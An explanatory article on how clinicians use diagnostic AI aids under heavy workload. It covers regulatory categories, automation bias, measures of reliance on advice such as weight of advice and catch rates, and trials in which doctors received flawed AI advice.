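# Diagnostic decision support under clinical workload: when advice becomes the decision

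## What it means for a diagnostic aid to advise or to decide

A diagnostic aid is software that takes in data about a patient, such as an image, a heart tracing or blood results, and returns information about what may be wrong with them. The output may be a box drawn on an X-ray, a warning that a patient could be developing sepsis, or a list of candidate diagnoses from a language model. Manufacturers sell most of these products as advice, which the clinician is meant to weigh alongside everything else they know about the patient before deciding. Whether that happens depends on more than the software, and in good part on how busy the clinician is.

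Use of a diagnostic aid is advisory when the clinician forms a judgement of the case and can change the outcome when the aid is wrong. It is determinative when the output settles the diagnosis in practice, because nobody checks it well enough to change it. Both terms describe how people use the aid, regardless of whether its output is right.

Suppose a hospital has a program that draws boxes around suspicious areas on chest X-rays. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a current example, which the US Food and Drug Administration had just cleared for sale. On a quiet afternoon, a radiologist reads a film before she switches the boxes on and notices a faint shadow behind the heart. The software has boxed the end of a rib but not the shadow. She compares the film with last year's, dismisses the box, reports the shadow and asks for a CT scan.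 On a busy night, she has sixty films waiting and a trauma team on the phone. She opens a similar film with the boxes already showing, sees that the boxed area is only a rib, and reports a normal chest.

The software and its label were the same on both shifts, but in the afternoon the missing box did no harm, while at night it determined what the report said. If neither film had shown a shadow, the two reports would have read the same, so an observer can learn little from finished reports about how the software was used.

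### The roles a product can have

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, classify image-reading software by what it does with its findings. Detection software marks parts of an image that may be abnormal. The definition excludes software that replaces the radiologist's review, sorts cases by urgency, or recommends a diagnosis. The boxes on the chest film are an example of detection.

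Other software suggests a diagnosis by characterising a finding, for instance by rating a lesion on a mammogram as suspicious for cancer. Under eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the clinical user still makes the decisions about diagnosis and management. A rule published in June 2025 covers products that both locate and describe a finding, such as a fracture. These products, too, must not replace a complete review by the clinician.

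Triage software reorders a worklist or notifies staff that an urgent-looking scan has arrived, without giving a diagnosis. It is not allowed to point to a location in the image or remove cases from the reading queue. According to its entry in FDA's *Product Classification*, the software also passes on nothing from its image analysis except the notification.

A manufacturer must prove different things depending on the software's role. For triage software, it must show effective triage, for example that prioritised scans reach a clinician sooner. For marks and suggested diagnoses, it must show that readers (the clinicians who interpret the images) perform better with the product when they use it according to the instructions, and the labelling must describe the intended reading protocol. The case for a detection aid therefore rests on how the software performs with a reader who follows the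 protocol, and on the crowded night the reader was contributing little. The manufacturer also measures the software alone, but the rule does not require it to show that the marks are good enough to act on without a reader.

Autonomous diagnostic software gives a result that no clinician has to back up by interpreting the image. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* describes IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first device authorised in the US to give a screening decision in this way. A doctor uploads photographs of the patient's retinas. If the images are good enough, the software returns either a finding of more than mild diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes), with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist, or a negative result, with an instruction to screen again in 12 months. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database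 now lists several makers in this class, including AEYE Health and Eyenuk.

IDx-DR is explicitly intended for determinative use, and the regulator assessed it for that use. Determinative use is a problem only when a regulator assessed the software as advice but its output determines the decision in practice.

### Three levels of significance

Regulators in many countries share a vocabulary for this, developed by their voluntary association, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) distinguishes three levels of significance that a product's information can have for a healthcare decision. The information can inform clinical management, which means it sets out options or gathers data without triggering immediate or near-term action. It can drive clinical management by helping a clinician towards a diagnosis, sorting patients by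 urgency or identifying early signs of disease, and so guide the next test or treatment. Or it can treat or diagnose, which means it leads to action immediately or soon. This level and the seriousness of the patient's condition together determine the product's category, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive management | Inform management |
|---|---|---|---|
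| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Two of the document's examples concern skin lesions that may be cancer. Software that maps the lesion's growth pattern and identifies it as malignant or benign falls in category IV. Software that supplies pictures and growth measurements to a clinician, who then makes the diagnosis, falls in category III. The disease is the same in both, but the second product is a category lower because a person is expected to make the decision.

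IMDRF's scheme takes account of time, but only as a property of the disease. IMDRF notes that a critical condition can progress so fast that it affects "the user's ability to reflect on the output information", whereas in a serious one the user normally has the chance to spot an erroneous recommendation. A slowly developing illness is therefore treated as leaving time for reflection, even if the department has a backlog of sixty films. The document also lists the user's reliance on the output, and the user's ability to detect wrong output, among the things that affect patient safety. Neither affects the category, which follows from the manufacturer's statement of intended use. That seems reasonable for a scheme that sorts products by their stated purpose, but it means the scheme doesn't account for how a tired reader behaves.

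IMDRF's later *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the levels with degrees of autonomy. A user weighs non-autonomous output when making a decision. Supervised output takes effect without anyone's approval, though a user watches and can intervene. Conditionally autonomous output takes effect without a user's involvement for some results only, and autonomous output always does. IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy is software that filters out normal findings by itself and refers abnormal ones to a clinician. A product of roughly this kind may already be on the European market. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that the company Vara obtained certification in September 2026 for breast-screening reports on normal exams without direct review by a radiologist. That is a brief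 trade-press item, and the terms of the certificate would need checking.

The chest X-ray software used on the night shift was labelled non-autonomous on this scale. In practice it worked like a conditionally autonomous product, because the radiologist examined what it had marked and passed the rest as normal.

### Label, procedure and actual use

A diagnostic aid's role can differ between its label, a hospital's procedure and actual use. The label gives the intended use, meaning the purpose and role that the manufacturer states and the regulator reviews. IMDRF offers manufacturers a sample statement that ends with a blank for how the output contributes to the final decision. In filling it in, the manufacturer describes how people it does not employ will use the output.

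Procedure is the hospital's or reading service's own arrangement of who opens what, in which order, and who signs. Natoe AI (2026), a company that reads scans remotely for hospitals, announced a service in which software writes a structured draft before the radiologist reviews the case. A board-certified radiologist then reviews, finalises and signs every report. The company calls the draft a workflow aid. Under this procedure, the draft exists before the radiologist has formed any view of the case.

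Radiologists can actually use an aid in different ways at the workstation under the same label and procedure. When DeepHealth (2026) launched its reporting software, it quoted a radiologist at its parent company, RadNet, who said that a structured report is "already waiting when I open a case", with findings and measurements filled in. He may check each finding carefully against the images, or he may mostly correct the wording. A signature on the report shows that somebody approved the text, but not whether they looked for anything it left out.

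Vendors are fairly open that hospitals want AI-drafted reports because imaging results are taking longer. When Aidoc (2026) announced software that drafts chest X-ray reports, it cited a Neiman Health Policy Institute study in which turnaround times for outpatient imaging more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. The FDA had given the software a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed a product's path to patients but does not clear it for sale. Aidoc names automation bias as a known risk of generative AI in reporting, and keeps final approval with the clinician. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, and doubts that people review such output effectively and consistently. It also notes that hospitals adopt these tools to reduce workload, and that clinicians may get that relief partly by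 checking less. US law includes a test of whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) treats software for time-critical decisions as failing that test, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

### Automation bias

The lapse on the night shift is usually called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, who describe a tendency to use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people let the aid's output replace their own search for evidence and their own weighing of it. This leads to commission errors, in which the person follows the aid's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the person misses something because the aid did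 not flag it.

Electrocardiograph machines commonly print a computer's interpretation along with the heart tracing, and accepting a wrong interpretation is a clinical example of commission. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted incorrect computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or with anticlotting drugs, which carry a risk of bleeding.

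The clearer figures on omission errors come from prescribing. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants worked through test scenarios with software that sometimes failed to give an alert when it should have. They missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no alert software, and most of the missed errors were serious. This is the same kind of mistake as overlooking a shadow on an image because the software did not box it. Incorrect support raised prescribing errors by 86.6%, but correct support cut them by 58.8%, which shows why people come to rely on such software.

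An error counts as automation bias only if the person would have avoided it without the aid. A radiologist who would have overlooked the shadow without the software has made a mistake, but automation bias does not explain it.

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, add that the effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. They also describe a related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor an imperfect system poorly. They say people are least likely to catch the system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and at the end of a shift. Reliability contributes because a better aid gives its user fewer chances to practise catching errors.

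### What "busy" covers

Workload is the demands on a clinician in a given period, including the number and difficulty of cases and any other tasks that must be done at the same time. It covers conditions that act in different ways. One is time pressure, which means having less time for a case than the clinician would otherwise take. Verification, which means checking the aid's output against the patient's data, is especially easy to skip under time pressure because the report can look complete without it.

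Parallel tasks can do harm even when the doctor has enough time overall. A doctor who stops reading a film to answer a question about another patient has to find her place again, and may resume at the software's marks because that is easiest. Fatigue builds up over a shift or a run of nights and can impair the reading of a case even when there is plenty of time. Alert volume is the number of warnings that reach a clinician. Each takes a moment to read, and if most prove useless, clinicians respond to them less and less, which is known as alert fatigue.

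Throughput pressure comes from the organization, through targets, staffing levels and queues that reward finishing more cases per hour. It often causes time pressure, but it can also affect clinicians who have time. A radiologist with ten minutes to spare may still not take a second look if her department counts only finished reports. These problems need different remedies. More minutes per case will help someone who is rushed but do little for someone in the eleventh hour of a shift, and neither a rest break nor a slower queue makes a useless alert worth reading. On an ordinary bad night all of these problems occur together, so it is hard to tell from hospital records which of them did the harm.

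Heavy workload can lead clinicians either to follow an aid unchecked or to ignore it. A clinician short of time may follow the aid without checking it, and then its use is determinative. A clinician flooded with alerts may dismiss them unread. The decision is then still the clinician's own, but the aid has also failed in its advisory role, because correct warnings are dismissed along with false ones. A doctor who considers an alert and rejects it for good reason, however, is using the aid as its maker intended. A count of overrides, the usual term for rejected or dismissed recommendations, does not separate these rejections from alerts dismissed unread.

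Staff can trust diagnostic software too little or too much, and correcting one failure can worsen the other. If a hospital makes its alerts louder so that nobody misses them, staff have more to click away. If it trains staff to distrust the software, they may stop reading its advice. The same person can also make both errors. A nurse who has dismissed thirty sepsis alerts since midnight may still assume that the next patient is well because no alert appeared.

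## How to measure the weight an aid carries

A hospital's records usually contain the aid's output and the clinician's signed report, but they don't show what the clinician would have concluded alone. Without that judgement, nobody can say how much the aid mattered. Most experiments obtain it with the judge-advisor system, a design that psychologists developed to study advice between people. The judge commits to an answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies that put AI in the advisor's place surged around 2020.

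### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that their final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an emergency doctor estimates a 20% chance that a patient has a blood clot in the lung. The aid estimates 60%, and she revises her estimate to 32%. She has moved 12 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the aid's, so the weight of advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 20% and 1 if she had adopted the aid's 60%. It would be negative if she had moved away from the advice and above 1 if she had gone past it.

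The average weight given to advice in general is about 0.3, according to the literature reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI, in which the average was about 0.54.

The fraction is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. A good doctor and a good aid will often agree, and all those cases drop out of the measure. If the two are close but not equal, the ratio can be misleadingly large. A doctor who starts at 20%, sees 22% from the aid and ends at 26% has a weight of advice of 3, which reflects the small gap more than her reliance on the aid. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which reports a forecasting experiment, handles this by leaving out gaps of less than five units and limiting all ratios to the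 range from 0 to 1. The average weights were then 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisors and 0.44 for a human expert. Limiting the ratios makes the averages less sensitive to extreme values, but it also hides the people who moved away from the advice.

A normalised form of the measure stays between 0 and 1 without any cutting:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

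For the doctor who moved from 20% to 32%, the normalised form gives 12 / (28 + 12), which is again 0.3. The two forms agree whenever the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. Outside that range the normalised form can mislead, because it doesn't show whether the doctor moved toward the advice or away from it. If she had reacted to the aid's 60% by dropping to 10%, she would score 0.17, which looks like mild acceptance.

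The normalised form also fails when the advice equals the doctor's first estimate. If she keeps her estimate, the result is zero divided by zero. If she changes it for some other reason, the two distances are equal and she scores exactly 0.5, however far she moved.

Researchers can avoid the division by fitting a regression across many cases that models the final estimate as a weighted mix of the first estimate and the advice. But when the doctor and the aid work from the same information, their estimates rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate their effects on the final estimate.

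Most diagnoses are not numbers, however. If a doctor says "no fracture" and the aid indicates a fracture, she can only keep her answer (a weight of 0) or switch (a weight of 1). Even with numerical estimates, the researcher needs to know the right answer as well as the weight of advice to tell whether moving toward the aid's estimate was a good idea.

### Changes for better and for worse

When researchers know the correct answer, they can classify the changes clinicians make after receiving advice. In a negative consultation, a clinician changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice, which is a commission error in the strict sense. In a positive consultation, correct advice leads the clinician to change a wrong first judgement to a correct one.

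How often an aid appears to mislead clinicians depends heavily on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 negative and 29 positive consultations in 560 aided assessments by pathology staff, and report the negative ones as a rate of about 7%. But a negative consultation is possible only when the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. If ten of 100 cases meet that condition and a clinician gives way in five of them, her rate is 5% of all cases, or 50% of the cases in which she could have been misled. The first figure measures how much harm the aid did in that mix of cases, and the second measures how well she resists wrong advice. A more accurate aid would lower the first figure even if her resistance stayed the same.

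The timing of the first judgement also matters. Some experiments ask for it moments before showing the advice, and people may defend an answer they have just given. Others collect it weeks earlier so that participants forget the cases, but then some of the changes will be ordinary inconsistency, since the same reader often judges the same image differently on two occasions. Neither design reproduces the situation of the radiologist on the night shift, who opened the film with the boxes already showing. She never formed a first judgement, so there is no baseline for measuring a change. Both designs therefore miss the kind of use in which advice is most likely to determine the decision.

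### Why agreement and override rates mislead

Agreement rates are easy to collect because they need only the advice and the final answer. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that, without the person's performance before the advice, researchers cannot separate reliance on the aid from an outcome that would have occurred anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that even with a first judgement, they cannot infer reliance in cases where that judgement already matched the advice.

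Override and agreement rates don't show whether clinicians overrule the right outputs. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two radiologists each overrule it 10 times. The first overrules the 10 wrong outputs and gets every case right. The second overrules 10 outputs at random. On average, she will reject 9 correct outputs and 1 wrong one, and finish with 82 correct cases, fewer than the 90 the aid gets right alone. Both radiologists have an override rate of 10% and an agreement rate of 90%.

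High agreement with an aid can be poor practice even when the results are good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes users who accept everything from an accurate system. They perform well, but they are merely complying, and they will be wrong whenever the system is.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) show how much clinicians' agreement with an aid can differ from its influence on them. They reanalysed four experiments in which more than 300 clinicians made about 15,000 decisions. Twelve radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans, 21 medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs), seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 274 specialists and trainees assessed endoscopy videos. Each clinician gave a first answer, saw the output of an aid that was right 70 to 80% of the time, and answered again.

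The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. In a negative consultation, for example, the first judgement is right but the advice and the final decision are wrong. Campagner and colleagues build a family of measures from the counts of these patterns. Their influence index compares how well clinicians agreed with the aid before and after seeing its output, corrected for chance agreement. Two other measures are ratios. One divides the odds of being misled by wrong advice by the odds of rightly resisting it. The other divides the odds of wrongly rejecting correct advice by the odds of rightly accepting it. In both, a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct response.

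| Study | Final agreement with aid | Decisions changed | Influence index | Misled vs rightly resisted | Wrongly rejected vs rightly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 8% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| X-ray | 72% | 24% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| ECG | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI | 71% | 6% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| All | 79% | 8% | 0.14 | 0.19 | 2.00 |

Across all four studies, clinicians ended up agreeing with the aid in 79% of decisions but changed their minds in only 8%, so most of the agreement existed before they saw the aid's output. Two accurate readers will often agree independently. In the knee study, the radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the aid 80%. Two readers with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no cases without seeing each other's answers, and the observed agreement was 71%. In the ECG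 study, clinician and aid were both wrong in 27% of the decisions on which they agreed.

The last two columns show less automation bias than people usually fear. In all four studies, clinicians who began with the right answer mostly kept it when the advice was wrong. In the knee study, clinicians kept a wrong answer after correct advice far more often than they gave up a right answer after wrong advice. However, the studies took place in calm conditions, with questionnaires and, in most of the studies, simulated aids. Clinicians also had to give a first answer every time, so the results describe people who had already judged the case. The endoscopy study supplied about 12,000 of the 15,000 decisions, so it dominates the bottom row.

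Some of the newer measures need careful interpretation. The influence index for the knee study is zero overall, which is hard to reconcile with the values between 0.03 and 0.18 that Campagner and colleagues report for every subgroup. Their score for appropriate reliance counts a case in which clinician and aid were both right from the start only if the clinician's confidence then rose. A radiologist who was already correct and certain can't become more confident, so her case is scored as poor reliance on the aid.

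They also estimate that the aid prevents one error in every 11 decisions, using a formula that depends on how much clinicians differ from each other. A plain count gives a smaller benefit. Clinicians changed 8% of decisions, and the share of changes that were for the better was 38 percentage points higher than the share that were for the worse. That is a net gain of about 3 in 100 decisions, or one error prevented in roughly 33.

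### When relying more is the right response

A clinician who gives more weight to an aid when she is rushed may be making a mistake, or she may be right to do so because her own estimates have become worse. We can tell which by working out how much weight the aid deserves.

Suppose the clinician and the aid both estimate a quantity, such as the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. Write σh for the spread (standard deviation) of the human's errors and σa for the aid's. If the final estimate gives weight w to the aid and 1 − w to the human, its error variance is

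(1 − w)²σh² + w²σa²

and this is smallest when

w = σh² / (σh² + σa²)

If the clinician's and the aid's estimates both have a spread of 10 points, the best weight on the aid is 0.50. The combined estimate then has a spread of about 7.1, better than either source alone, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If haste raises the clinician's spread to 15 and leaves the aid's at 10, the best weight on the aid becomes 225 / 325, or 0.69. Keeping the weight at 0.50 would then give a combined spread of 9.0, compared with 8.3 at 0.69.

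A rise in the weight of advice under time pressure is evidence of bias only if an experimenter shows that it exceeds what the decline in the accuracy of the clinician's own estimates justifies. As long as the errors are independent and the clinician's estimate contains any information, the formula puts the best weight on the aid below 1, so complete deference is never optimal.

Yes-or-no decisions add the problem of knowing when to defer to the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divides the person's shortfall into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

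Suppose a clinician and an aid disagree in 100 cases, with the aid right in 70 and the clinician right in the other 30. A clinician who could tell which 70 would get all 100 right. One who follows the aid in 70 cases picked at random has the same reliance level but gets only 58 right on average. She would get 70 right by following the aid every time. Telling her to trust the aid less, or to trust it more selectively without giving her a way to select, would not help. She needs information in the case that shows when the aid is likely to be wrong, and time to look at it.

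Campagner and colleagues object that Guo's definition leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. The reliance level alone does leave this out, but discrimination loss covers it.

### What correlated errors change

Clinicians and aids often look at the same image, and a faint shadow is hard for both. Their errors are then correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the best weight on the aid becomes

w = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

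When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is still 0.50, but combining them helps less. At a correlation of 0.5 the combined spread is 8.7, compared with 7.1 for independent errors. When one source is better, correlation increases the weight it should get. For the hurried clinician with a spread of 15 and an aid with a spread of 10, a correlation of 0.5 raises the best weight from 0.69 to 0.86, and the combined spread is 9.8, hardly better than the aid's own 10. At a correlation of two-thirds the best weight reaches 1, so including her estimate adds nothing, even though she looked at the case herself.

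A second reader is most useful when they have information the first lacks. A clinician who has examined the patient, or who knows about last year's operation, has information that isn't in the image. If she is rushed and looks only at the image, skipping the history, her estimate becomes less accurate and relies more on the same information as the aid's. Both changes reduce what she can contribute.

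People seem to be bad at accounting for the overlap between an AI's advice and what they already know. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve the performance of professional radiologists on average, but information about the patient's context did. The paper attributes the failure to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of what they had seen. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares these data with a new experiment and finds that people in both tended to hold on to their first assessment, although the AI was often more accurate.

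Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent, and so counting it twice. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia because of a hazy patch, and then sees that the aid suspects it too, may feel that she has two reasons when both come from the same patch. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that an informative AI signal can make decisions strictly worse for someone who makes this mistake, but not for someone who combines the evidence correctly.

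Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when adding an AI makes a person less accurate. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already holds. If the person ignores the overlap and otherwise trusts the AI fully, adding a weak AI lowers accuracy once overlap passes one half, because the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of the new evidence. If the person gives the AI only half as much weight, the threshold rises to three-quarters. Distrust can thus protect people from their own double-counting, and training that removes only the distrust could make them less accurate.

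Kong and colleagues tested the model on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, a task very different from diagnosis in a reading room. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data provide a good estimate of this distrust but little evidence of how much people double-counted, so the second half of the model rests mainly on theory.

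### What a review is worth

Often the clinician doesn't blend two estimates. She receives a finished output, such as a draft report, and either lets it stand or changes it. What her review adds depends on three numbers: the aid's error rate (e), the catch rate (c), which is the share of the aid's errors that she corrects, and the rate at which she wrongly overrides correct output (o). The error rate after review is

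final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The final error rate is the sum of the aid's errors that the clinician lets through and the errors she introduces by overriding correct outputs. Suppose the aid is wrong in 10% of cases and she overrides 2% of its correct outputs. If she catches 60% of its errors, the final error rate is 5.8%, just over half the aid's own. If haste cuts her catch rate to 30%, the final error rate rises to 8.8%. At a catch rate of 15%, it is 10.3%, which is higher than it would be with no review.

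The break-even point, where the errors caught equal the errors introduced, is c = o(1 − e)/e, or 18% here. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw deliberately wrong AI ratings of mammograms. Inexperienced readers still gave the correct rating in 19.8% of those cases, and very experienced readers in 45.5%. With the other numbers as above, the inexperienced readers would catch only slightly more errors than they introduced.

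The share of an aid's errors that a clinician must catch to break even rises steeply as the aid improves. If she wrongly overrides 2% of its correct output, she must catch 38% of its errors when it errs in 5% of cases, and 98% when it errs in 2%. If a hospital buys a better aid but keeps the same hurried review, the review may now do more harm than good. People may also override a better aid less often, which would lower the break-even share, but the two changes may not balance.

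The formula covers both ways an advisory role can fail. A clinician who signs everything unread is using the aid determinatively. Her catch rate is zero and she overrides nothing, so the final error rate equals the aid's. A clinician who is impatient with the aid may keep her catch rate at 60% but override 10% of its correct outputs, which makes the final error rate 13%.

In the 2023 version of the radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues use calculations like these to conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, the best arrangement gives each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance. Their result is about average accuracy, however, and the formula above has the same limitation. It counts a needless follow-up scan and a missed cancer as one error each. A review that raises the total number of errors could still be worth having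 if it removes the most dangerous ones.

### Where the missed cases are

Whether a hurried review removes the dangerous errors depends on which patients the clinician checks. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, an aid with 90% sensitivity would flag 90 of them, and with 90% specificity it would correctly leave 810 of the other 900 unflagged.

| | Disease | No disease | Chance of disease |
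|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

A clinician with little time will naturally spend it on the flagged group, where half the patients are ill. Among the unflagged, she would have to read 82 cases on average to find one with the disease. But all ten patients the aid missed are in that group, so careful work on the flagged cases can clear up to 90 false alarms without recovering any of the misses. If she skips the unflagged cases, the hospital will find at most 90% of the patients who have the disease, however good a reader she is.

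Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people spot faint targets, helps separate what is reasonable here from what isn't. It distinguishes between how well an observer can tell a target from the background and how much evidence the observer requires before reporting one. The right amount of evidence depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

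Before the aid runs, the odds against disease are 9 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the clinician should report disease only when what she sees is at least nine times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. For an unflagged patient the odds against disease are 81 to 1, so it should be at least 81 times as likely. For a flagged patient the odds are even, so it need only be equally likely. It is therefore rational for her to relax somewhat over unflagged films. But misses are usually worse than false alarms, and the worse they are, the less evidence she should require. If a miss were 81 times as bad as a false alarm, she should treat an unflagged film as she would treat a flagged one if the two errors were equally bad.

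This argument is about how to judge evidence that she has already gathered, but a hurried reader may never gather it, and omission errors often begin that way. Even looking at the right spot may not be enough. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla in the scan, though most had looked straight at it. Correlated errors add to the problem, because many of the ten missed patients will have the faint or unusual signs that a tired person also overlooks.

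In screening, where disease is rarer, flags are more often false and missing flags are more often right. At 1% prevalence, only about 8% of the patients flagged by the same aid have the disease, as do 0.1% of those it doesn't flag. Frequent false flags can lead to alert fatigue, and staff learn to stop looking when there is no flag.

A single catch rate can hide this. In the example with 10% prevalence, the aid makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases: 90 false alarms and ten misses. Suppose the clinician corrects 60% of the false alarms and one of the ten misses. Her overall catch rate is 55%, about three times the break-even value of 18%, but nine sick patients still go home with a normal report. To discover this, the hospital would have to count the two kinds of error separately, which means paying someone to re-read about 820 unflagged cases to find the ten misses.

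## Accepting wrong advice when there is time to check

Clinicians accept some wrong advice even when they aren't rushed, so any claim about the effect of workload has to start from that baseline. Suppose radiologists accept 45% of an aid's wrong suggestions on a busy shift and 36% on a quiet one. Haste would account for nine percentage points, and radiologists in a fully staffed department would still accept 36% of the wrong suggestions. Several experiments have measured how clinicians respond to wrong advice without deliberately rushing them.

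### Doctors given flawed language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half had access to the unmodified recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

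Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice, a wider gap of 18.3 points after adjustment.

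These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, the adjusted gap on the remaining three is about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger still among doctors who read the wrong advice.

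The 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lack of help from correct advice, and the two are hard to separate because the trial had no group without ChatGPT. A doctor who ignored a flawed recommendation and worked the case out alone could still score lower than a colleague who received a correct one.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through similar cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. If correct advice adds so little, most of the loss in Pakistan was harm from the wrong advice. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the doctors and the model were different, and the training in Pakistan may have made participants better at using good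 advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the evidence that reliance on AI harms diagnosis as a "signal", his term for findings that rest on a single study or on a design that leaves other explanations open.

### Missed cancers and false flags

An image-reading aid can mark something harmless or fail to mark disease. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared these errors. Their ten mammogram readers came from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then the same 60 six weeks later with marks from Lunit, a commercial AI product. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

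The researchers chose a set on which the software did badly. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 women who had no cancer. In the other 32 cases, it correctly marked 26 cancers and left six normal mammograms unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided (ten cancers) to 39% with the AI (five or six). The additional misses look like omission errors in the strict sense, since the same readers found more of these cancers without help.

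The false flags had the opposite effect. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% on the wrongly marked cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a normal mammogram on which the software put three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it when they read it alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers, even though the software had flagged the area.

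Readers may simply have demanded more evidence in the second round, when they had the AI, which would also explain both results. They recalled fewer women of either kind for further tests, 39% rather than 71% of the women whose cancer the software had missed and 61% rather than 79% of the healthy women it had wrongly flagged. Since everyone read unaided first, the study can't rule out such a general shift. But the fall was larger for the missed cancers, and Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' eye movements changed only in cases where the software was wrong. Both facts suggest that readers were responding in some way to the errors themselves.

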